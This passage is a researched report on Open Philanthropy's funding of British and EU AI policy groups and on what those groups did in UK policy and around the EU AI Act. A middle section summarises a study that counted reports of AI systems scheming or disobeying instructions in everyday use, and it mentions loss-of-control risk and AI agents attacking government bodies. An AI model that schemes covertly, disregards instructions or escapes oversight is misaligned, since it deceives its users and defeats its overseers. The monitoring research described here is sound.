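# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy organisations in the UK and the EU

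## What is Open Philanthropy, and which UK and European AI policy groups has it funded?

Open Philanthropy is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that has been called Coefficient Giving since 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity, housing and artificial intelligence. Its AI funding covers technical safety research and "AI governance", which is work on the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI systems. Part of the governance money has gone to think tanks, university centres and training schemes in Britain and continental Europe, including some that took an interest in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

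Three claims about Open Philanthropy's funding need separate evidence: that a group took a grant, that it shares the funder's outlook, and that its work changed what a government did. Arguments about the funding tend to conflate them. The grants come first because they are the easiest to establish.

### Whose money it is

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends them to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

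Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants. Its staff find a group, investigate it and decide on a sum, which another funder then pays. That funder is usually Good Ventures, which lists its awards on its own website. A typical entry is *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, for $2.8 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. "General support" means that the recipient may spend the money on any of its work. Other grants are for a named project, such as the training scheme in Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, an award that also covered some running costs.

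The distinction between recommending a grant and paying for it used to be mostly a formality, but it matters more now that other donors also take Coefficient Giving's advice. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), so Tuna and Moskovitz still supplied about four-fifths. Their share is probably higher in AI, because outside donors had given mostly to global health, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reported when the organisation changed its name.

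The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants for AI safety alone in 2025, worth about $400 million, and will give about $1 billion in 2026. These are best guesses from public information, and the 2025 figure excludes grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish. The next funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million in 2025.

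Open Philanthropy chooses causes using a method from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes three tests for a cause: how many individuals it affects and how deeply, how little funding it already receives, and how much progress more funding could bring. Tuna and Moskovitz have also funded the movement. Many people who work at AI safety groups have taken part in it, so a group can share Open Philanthropy's outlook without ever having received a grant.

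### Why it pays for AI governance

Open Philanthropy explains its reasons for funding AI governance most fully in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The post dates from about December 2020, since it calls Joe Biden President-Elect and lists grants up to 2020. It opens with a success from 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the security of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, one of the task force's authors, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped to draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of warheads. The author cautions that AI is a very different case. The funder's hope of affecting legislation is still explicit, since the post names "AI governance practice and influence" as something it aims to support.

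This work focuses on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy placed the work in the longtermist part of its portfolio, which is based on the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present choices.

What is striking is how little the staff professed to know about which policies to want. Would tighter regulation in the US and Europe reduce catastrophic risk? Or would it raise the risk, by handing an advantage to states with lower safety standards? Open Philanthropy did not know, and said the same about speeding up AI development. It called this "sign uncertainty", doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad at all, and worked through what the doubt costs. Take a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its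 expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. Now move 20 points of the "nothing" to a loss of 100 units:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000, so the grant is half as cost-effective even though its chance of success has not changed. A funder that makes risky bets on large wins can accept many failures, but it has much less room for grants that might do harm.

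On that reasoning, the early money went largely to research, training and advice, and to a few aims that staff had come to think sound, such as better ways to gain assurance about advanced AI systems. Most of it went to American recipients. Of the 37 grants in the post's list, nine went to Oxford University or to 80,000 Hours, a British careers-advice charity, and only two of those nine were mainly for AI governance. No organisation in an EU country appears by name.

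The position has since shifted. In its *Request for Proposals*, an AI governance call that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for government policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. It also sought work on legal liability and on practices that AI companies could adopt or "be required to implement". Its staff have presumably become more confident that some rules help. However, the call does not retract the older doubt, and it offered to fund research arguing that a proposal would be unfeasible or unwise.

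In 2020 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund groups with no interest in transformative AI, provided their work seemed likely to help. In the later call, it told applicants that knowing its perspective would probably improve their odds, but it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A grant is therefore fairly weak evidence that a group shares Open Philanthropy's outlook.

### The direct grants

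The table lists grants to groups in Britain and groups working on EU policy. "Before Nov 2025" marks grants that Open Philanthropy published under its old name and whose month is uncertain. The Oxford date is inferred from the grant's position in the funder's list, next to grants from February 2025.

| Recipient | Place | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK | Aug 2024 | £4,000,000 (about $5,119,246) over three years, plus matching of up to £3,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
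| GovAI | UK | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | UK | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | UK | Nov 2024 | $400,000 over two years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | UK | Nov 2024 | $600,000 over three years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | UK | Feb 2025 | $2,995,207 (two grants) | General support | Good Ventures |
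| GovAI | UK | Feb 2025 | $441,613 | Building the AI governance field | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | UK | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford | UK | Early 2025 (inferred) | £4,251,555 (about $5,423,018) over four years | Technical programme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Open Philanthropy |
| Tony Blair Institute for Global Change | UK | Before Nov 2025 | $636,000 over two years | AI governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings | Open Philanthropy |
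| ERA | UK | Before Nov 2025 | £1,876,458 (about $2,344,072) | Two AI research fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| Pivotal Research | UK | Before Nov 2025 | £686,000 (about $866,446) | Fellowships for students | Open Philanthropy |
| Talos Network | EU | July 2024 | $662,378 | General support; careers in European AI policy | Open Philanthropy |
| Talos Network | EU | After July 2024 | $1,493,840 (two grants) | General support | Good Ventures |
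| Training for Good | EU | Jan 2025 | $461,069 (two grants) | EU Tech Policy Fellowship and running costs | Good Ventures |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | EU and Latin America | Before Nov 2025 | $110,000 | AI policy research and science diplomacy | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,461,194 over two years for general support of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The institute is not in the table because it is based in Geneva, which is outside both the UK and the EU.

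GovAI is the largest recipient here by a wide margin, with about $12.7 million between May 2023 and June 2025, not counting further support in December 2021 and May 2025. EU funding is much smaller. The three grants for training people for EU policy careers, two to Talos and one to Training for Good, total $2,617,287 ($461,069 + $662,378 + $1,493,840), roughly half the Centre for Long-Term Resilience grant. By comparison, Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* is a single award of $11,510,081 to a US think tank, more than four times the three EU grants combined.

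Under the matching offer to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the funder would add one pound for each pound the centre raised elsewhere, up to £3 million. If the centre used the whole offer, it would receive £10 million in total, £7 million of it on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The centre may have drawn less than the full match.

General support grants can't be traced to particular policy papers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on biosecurity, and its grant is listed under both headings, so counting the whole sum as AI funding overstates the amount. These rows also omit recipients' other income, which is needed to judge how much they depend on Open Philanthropy.

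The grant amounts Open Philanthropy publishes can change. It once listed GovAI's May 2023 grant as $1,500,000, with a note that it had updated the figure in March 2024. After another update that July, it listed the grant as $3,000,000. Totals calculated in spring 2024 therefore used the lower figure.

The table is also incomplete. It stops at June 2025, though the giving may have continued after that, and some grants are not public. The change of name has also made the record harder to search, because Coefficient Giving replaced its central database with a separate page of featured grants for each fund. In the same announcement, it conceded that the "radical transparency" of its early years "didn't scale well".

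### Indirect routes

Some money reaches policy groups through intermediaries. Good Ventures lists $450,000 for GovAI, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, to fund visits by three researchers. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, received €720,000 (about $770,076) for a project with the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, on policies to reduce existential risks from AI. Open Philanthropy published that grant under Longview's name, so a search for policy institutes would miss it.

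Donor-advised funds can hide a donor's identity more thoroughly. The donor pays into an account at a public charity and recommends grants from it. The charity makes the payment, so the recipient's accounts may name only the charity.

A third route runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019. The fund uses a procedure called the S-Process, in which evaluators set out the order in which they would spend money and donors decide whose judgement to back. Its call for the 2026 round named Tallinn alone as the funder. In the published results, however, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" as the source of many grants, with two amounts that appear to follow the order of the names. These are the round's main recipients in UK and European AI policy, apart from The Future Society, whose donors come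 up with the AI Act below:

| Recipient | Place | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | UK | $149,000, plus $206,000 in matching | $1,246,000 |
| PauseAI Global | Netherlands | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| Apollo Research | UK | $9,000 | $306,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK | $429,000, plus $650,000 in matching | $3,000 |
| GovAI | UK | $552,000, plus $274,000 in matching | None |
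| Legal Safety Lab | Netherlands | $681,000, plus $90,000 in matching | None |
| French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) | France | $145,000, plus $53,000 in matching | None |
| European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | Netherlands | $142,000 | None |
| PauseAI Deutschland | Germany | $38,000 | None |
| Simon Institute | Switzerland | $143,000, plus $138,000 in matching | None |

The matching sums are pledges that depend on the group raising money elsewhere. Moskovitz's part comes to about $2 million, most of it for the Oxford China Policy Lab. This does not belong in Coefficient Giving's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Moskovitz personally, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so these are gifts from the same donor on other people's advice. Some of this money also goes through intermediaries. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative receives the Oxford lab's money, and the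 charity Founders Pledge receives the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's.

Moskovitz has since tried a similar channel. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced a platform where several donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants they all like. Donors can pay from their donor-advised funds. The tentative budget for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz.

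### From open calls to grants that staff seek out

European groups could apply to Coefficient Giving for funding until 25 January 2026. It accepted short expressions of interest from any country in six areas, including policy development, law and international governance, and suggested spending no more than an hour on the form. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving held requests for general support to a higher standard than requests for a single project. Organisations without charitable status under US law faced extra checks, and the funder warned that local rules on foreign money might cause delays. Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other donors might fund a successful proposal.

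When it closed the call, Coefficient Giving said it expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026, but that its staff would spend more of their time finding and filling gaps themselves. Berger set the same goal for the whole organisation, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* already says that the organisation's grants usually come from staff research and less often from applications. For a small policy group in Brussels or Warsaw, this probably means that being known to the staff now matters more than a good application. Coefficient Giving said it was likely to open more AI governance calls but had not decided when.

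## What have the funded British groups done in UK AI policy?

The groups have mostly advised officials, published proposals and trained people who then went to work in or near government. Their effect is hard to measure, partly because Britain has set up an expert body to test advanced AI but has not passed a law to regulate the technology.

### UK AI policy since 2023

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. According to the House of Lords Library, the white paper set principles for the use of AI and left the technology itself unregulated. The same year, ministers set up a taskforce on the most advanced models, chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth, and in November they hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.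 The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has no regulatory powers, so it depends on developers letting it test their models.

Legislation has moved much more slowly. In February 2024 ministers accepted that the most advanced AI would need binding requirements, and Labour promised some before winning that July's election. More than a year later, the bill still had no published scope or consultation date, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026. He had hinted at tougher enforcement before taking office, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) found his approach more scattered in practice.

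Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. At home, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The government turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. On 12 October, ministers promised to consider how the bill's regime could help them identify serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

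A week later they tabled an amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents that left the detail to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that what appears to be the same clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

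Britain still has no general law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In an interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that American and Chinese firms dominate the field, so a British law would have limited effect and might lead to the country losing access to new models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) and Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) both covered the interview.

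### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that works on extreme risks. It was originally called Alpenglow, and its registered company is still Alpenglow Group Limited. Its early interests were AI, biosecurity and climate change, according to old versions of its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. It later dropped climate change and added government risk management in general. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, on Britain's resilience to extreme risks.

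Much of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's work happens out of public view. It advises on policy decisions and looks for their weak points, holds workshops, and helps to place experts in government, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. By its own account, between March and May 2024 it wrote a brief for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on how frontier AI developers should govern risk, sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments, and gave evidence to committees in both Houses of Parliament. It also attended a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and briefed Labour representatives on how a government might organise its risk management.

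That is a lot of access for a small organisation, and it covered both main parties just before an election. Anyone can check the evidence to Parliament, but the public account of the advice to departments comes from the centre itself. Readers can't tell from a list of documents sent what officials did with them.

The centre also claims a part in two national strategies, the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 and the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023. *Future Proof* came out a year before the defence strategy. The centre published biosecurity proposals in September 2022 and a paper on pandemic threats in February 2023, a few months before the biosecurity strategy. This timing is compatible with influence, but officials could have read the publications without using them. The case for influence rests on the centre's own account, and would be much stronger with evidence such as a government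 acknowledgement or a draft that changed after the centre's advice.

The main outside endorsement comes from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, which recommended the centre to donors in August 2023. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Sammy Martin writes that the centre has worked directly with senior officials on AI and biosecurity for several years. This is better evidence of access than of results. Founders Pledge is also not a neutral judge, since it gave the centre $100,000 in 2026 and receives the centre's money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

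### From incident reports to emergency powers

The centre's proposal for AI incident reporting is a better test because it is public and specific, and ministers later took up the subject. Verdict reported that the centre released it just before the July 2024 election to try to influence the next government. *AI incident reporting*, by Shaffer Shane, started from aviation and medicine, where authorities collect reports of failures and investigate them. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of them. It could miss a chatbot giving dangerous advice, or an automated system wrongly cutting off someone's benefits.

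Shaffer Shane asked the department to do three things:

1. Set up a system for government bodies to report failures in their own use of AI, perhaps by extending the existing standard under which they disclose their algorithms.
2. Ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps in reporting are.
3. Build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly beginning with a pilot database.

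These requests were modest, and the department could have started on them without a new act of Parliament. By September 2025 the centre was asking for much more. *Preparing for AI security incidents* proposed that the expected AI bill should oblige companies to report serious incidents. It also proposed emergency powers for ministers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to a model during a crisis. TIME, which received the report before publication, thought the approach might appeal to other countries with little jurisdiction over the big AI developers. According to Whittaker, the centre modelled its plan on Britain's approach to biological security and asked for a published AI Security Strategy to match.

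The same ideas came up repeatedly in Westminster a year later. In September 2026 peers called for emergency powers that included an "AI kill switch" (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government's October announcement covered incidents and near misses. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to halt a model's deployment among its ten gaps.

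The centre may have helped to circulate these ideas, but politicians had plenty of other reasons to take them up. Shaffer Shane wrote in 2024 that experts, the US and Chinese governments and the EU broadly agreed on the need for incident reporting. In the weeks before the October announcement, Breese noted, there were reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Politicians would probably have taken up the subject after those events anyway.

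The committee's finding also shows that, more than two years after the centre first proposed a reporting system, Britain still had no mandatory one.

### What the centre did in 2025 and 2026

The centre's later work has concentrated on "loss of control", in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which keeps a copy of the centre's AI page from March 2026, lists four reports in just over four months. The emergency powers paper came first, followed by one on Britain's international role in December 2025 and two on loss of control in February 2026, including one on a prototype "observatory" for detecting incidents.

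*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the research behind that observatory. "Scheming" here means the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users do not share. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory tests, which critics thought too artificial. To find cases in ordinary use, the centre's researchers searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They filtered the posts and scored the remaining reports on a nine-point scale. After removing duplicates, they counted reports scoring five or more as incidents.

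The researchers found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, but growing use of AI agents might explain much of it. The count also covers "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disregarding an instruction, which need not involve deception. The researchers found no catastrophic cases. They recommended more investment in this kind of monitoring. That is reasonable because nobody else was doing it across all models, though the centre would be an obvious candidate for the funding.

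The British government paid for the study through the AI Security Institute, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). If the summary is right, this funding is stronger evidence that the centre works with government than anything in the centre's own lists. It would also mean that a British public body, as well as an American philanthropist, has financed the centre's case for incident monitoring.

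The centre also campaigns more than it used to. Founders Pledge's $100,000 grant was for polling and communications, including coordinating messages among groups that favour AI safety. Martin justified the grant by arguing that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions had weakened, and that defending them would cost far less than rebuilding them. By then the centre had secured coverage in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*.

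### Which work could Open Philanthropy have paid for?

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to the centre dates from August 2024, so it could not have funded the centre's best-known early work.

| Policy event or work by the centre | Date | Could the August 2024 grant have paid for the centre's part? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | No |
| Biological Security Strategy | June 2023 | No |
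| AI risk guide with the Alan Turing Institute | August 2023 | No |
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | No |
| Incident reporting proposal | June 2024 | No |
| Emergency powers report | September 2025 | Yes |
| Loss of control reports | February 2026 | Yes |
| *Scheming in the wild* | 2026 | In part, alongside the AI Security Institute |

The centre's early funding came mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it more than $2.8 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. The EA Infrastructure Fund and the Powoki Foundation each gave $100,000. The centre's 2022 annual report also mentions more than £1 million from a private foundation interested mainly in impact investing, social responsibility and grants for low- and middle-income countries, a description that does not seem to fit Good Ventures.

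That list includes no Open Philanthropy grant, and Open Philanthropy's published grants to the centre include none from before August 2024. But the list of other funders stops in 2022, so Open Philanthropy could have made an unpublished or indirect grant in the following two years.

The centre's opinions also predate the grant. In its 2023 response to the white paper, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that parts of the document risked quickly going out of date. That August it published a guide for UK policymakers, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), with CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guide acknowledges support from the institute's defence and security programme. In February 2024, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson's *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation* welcomed the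 idea of binding rules for the most advanced AI but complained that ministers were moving too slowly. Open Philanthropy seems to have backed a group that already held these views. The grant may have let it hire more people and publish faster, which is a form of influence, though not over the group's opinions.

### GovAI, Oxford and the Tony Blair Institute

GovAI is a different case because Open Philanthropy has supported it since at least December 2021. Its best-known contribution is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper written for governments by a large group that included staff of AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, a duty on developers to give regulators information, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. It appeared two months after Open Philanthropy granted GovAI $3 million for general support, so the funder's money could well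 have helped to pay for it. British ministers adopted the word "frontier" for their taskforce that September, two months before the Bletchley summit. The paper had helped to popularise the term, but AI companies were using it too.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes the group's research as "directly informing policymaking processes across the UK, Europe, and the US". This is the group's own account, and it is too general to test.

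The movement of people is easier to document. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* records 74 participants in its three-month fellowships that year, with groups in both Washington and London for the first time, and lists the AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, worked at GovAI when it was part of Oxford University, then led OpenAI's governance team. Because she worked at OpenAI in between, her appointment is weak evidence that a grant to GovAI bought a place in government, though it does show how small the field is.

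Open Philanthropy funds technical research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One of the initiative's main outputs is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report on how states could check that rivals were keeping to an agreement about AI. Its natural audience is diplomats and officials preparing to negotiate one. The grant probably dates from early 2025, so some of the research may have begun before the money arrived. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised to give more details of support for British work on "AI verification", which it described as checking claims about how developers build and test their systems. The subjects overlap, but that alone does not show that the Oxford report influenced ministers.

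Open Philanthropy gave the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change money for papers, roundtables and briefings on AI governance. In June 2023, the institute's paper *A New National Purpose* proposed that British ministers create a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI. The government announced its AI Safety Institute less than five months later. The timing is again consistent with influence, though the government already had its taskforce by then. The month of the Open Philanthropy grant is uncertain, so there is no good basis for linking the grant to this paper.

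These groups agree that governments need the expertise to understand and test advanced AI, but they agree much less about how governments should use it. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers licensing developers before anything goes wrong. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has put more emphasis on incident reporting and emergency powers. The Blair institute's 2023 paper was largely about British competitiveness and advised ministers to diverge from EU regulation while letting British firms meet EU standards voluntarily. Oxford's verification work mostly concerns agreements between states and could support strict or lenient ones.

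Where the groups say similar things, shared staff and co-authors may explain it as well as shared funding does. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is also a GovAI affiliate, and her GovAI page features *Frontier AI Regulation* among her publications. She was working on that paper with GovAI's researchers more than a year before Open Philanthropy made its grant to the Centre.

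## Who paid for the groups that worked on the EU AI Act, and what did they do?

Open Philanthropy's documented spending on EU policy went mainly to training people for jobs in and around Brussels. The Future Society, often named as its European grantee, declared donors other than Open Philanthropy for 2023, when negotiators settled the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Open Philanthropy's funding was more directly connected to the rules later, when staff from two British groups it funds helped write the Code of Practice.

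### How general-purpose AI came into the Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would face strict duties as "high-risk", while most other software would face few or none. Sorting by use worked badly for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because they have no single use.

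Member states began adding provisions on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for duties on companies that build "foundation models", its term for roughly the same technology. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators still reached a deal in December.

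The final law sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, supervises compliance.

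The duties are broadly worded, so the Act provided for a Code of Practice to fill in the detail. Drafting began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties started to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules. Parliament passed the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. That part took effect on 27 July. The biggest change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), is a delay to the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for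 AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The omnibus left the rules on general-purpose models largely unchanged, as ComplexDiscovery noted after the Council's final vote. But it gave the AI Office more power by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, according to the Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

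Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The part of the Act that AI safety groups cared about most has therefore survived the simplification drive nearly intact.

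### The Future Society in Brussels

The Future Society is a nonprofit registered in Boston that works on AI governance in the United States and Europe. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces its entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU institutions. The entry lists the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. Four people spent part of their time on EU work, the equivalent of two full-time posts.

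Two of its 2023 papers dealt with features of the final law. *Giving Agency to the AI Act* compared designs for an EU-level body to enforce the legislation. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published that September, proposed sorting general-purpose models into tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most advanced. The Act includes both tiers and an AI Office.

The case that The Future Society influenced the Act is weaker for the AI Office, because Parliament's June 2023 text already included one, as an independent body with its own legal personality. The negotiators chose to put it inside the Commission. The timing fits better for the tiers, because Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a tiered design in October, a few weeks after the paper. But Parliament had already written separate duties for foundation models, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order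 that also used training compute to identify the most powerful models. The idea was widely discussed by then, and The Future Society was one of several groups arguing for it.

The organisation did have access while the decisions were open. LobbyFacts lists five meetings about the Act with the cabinets of commissioners, meaning their personal teams of advisers:

| Date | Cabinet | Official | Subject |
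|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2023 | Věra Jourová | Werner Stengg | AI Act |
| 23 November 2023 | Thierry Breton | Maurits-Jan Prinz | AI Act |
| 30 November 2023 | Věra Jourová | Werner Stengg | AI Act |
| 11 March 2024 | Margrethe Vestager | Werner Stengg | Implementation and the set-up of the AI Office |
| 27 June 2024 | Margrethe Vestager | Werner Stengg | Governance and implementation |

The two November meetings took place in the last weeks before the deal, when three of the EU's largest countries were trying to keep binding duties for these models out of the law. The list gives only a subject line for each meeting, so it doesn't show what The Future Society asked for or whether anyone acted on it. Four of the five meetings were with the same adviser, which suggests a working relationship with one official more than broad reach across the Commission. But the list leaves out lower-ranking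 officials, members of Parliament and national governments, so it probably understates the group's contacts.

The group kept working on the law after 2023. By September 2024 it was listing the consultation and working groups for the Code of Practice among its targets, and The Future Society's *Press Room* includes a May 2026 article titled *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*.

### The Future Society's donors

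The Future Society declared a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023. Five donors account for nearly all of it:

| Donor | Declared amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

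The euro figures may be slightly too high. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future Society* (2023) lists its grant to the group as $365,000, so the group seems to have entered at least one dollar amount as euros. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and publishes Uuk's newsletter on the Act, gave The Future Society another $120,000 in April 2024.

Grants from Silicon Valley Community Foundation are harder to trace, because it hosts donor-advised funds and the money may have come from someone else. Kindora's *Future Society Inc*, a summary of American tax filings, shows two grants from the community foundation totalling $1.8 million but does not name an original donor. Kindora's figures need some caution, since the summary reports $4.5 million in foundation grants but lists only about $2.2 million. No public document shows whose money it was, so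 it cannot be attributed to Open Philanthropy or any other donor.

Jaan Tallinn's support for The Future Society is much better documented. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists five grants from him between 2020 and 2025, totalling $658,000. The largest was $336,000 in 2025.

The table for the fund's 2026 round lists Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as joint sources for The Future Society, with $42,000 and a matching pledge of $150,000 apparently from Tallinn and $277,000 from Moskovitz. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, so the group has now been awarded money from that donor through another organisation's selection process. The award came nearly three years after the deal on the Act, so it can't have paid for The Future Society's work on the negotiations.

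Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears as a donor in any of these records. But the register data stops at 2023, and Coefficient Giving no longer keeps a single database of its grants, so an unpublished or indirect grant is possible. The Future Society did receive Moskovitz's money in 2026, but on present evidence, calling it an Open Philanthropy grantee is wrong, or at least unsupported.

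### Training people for Brussels

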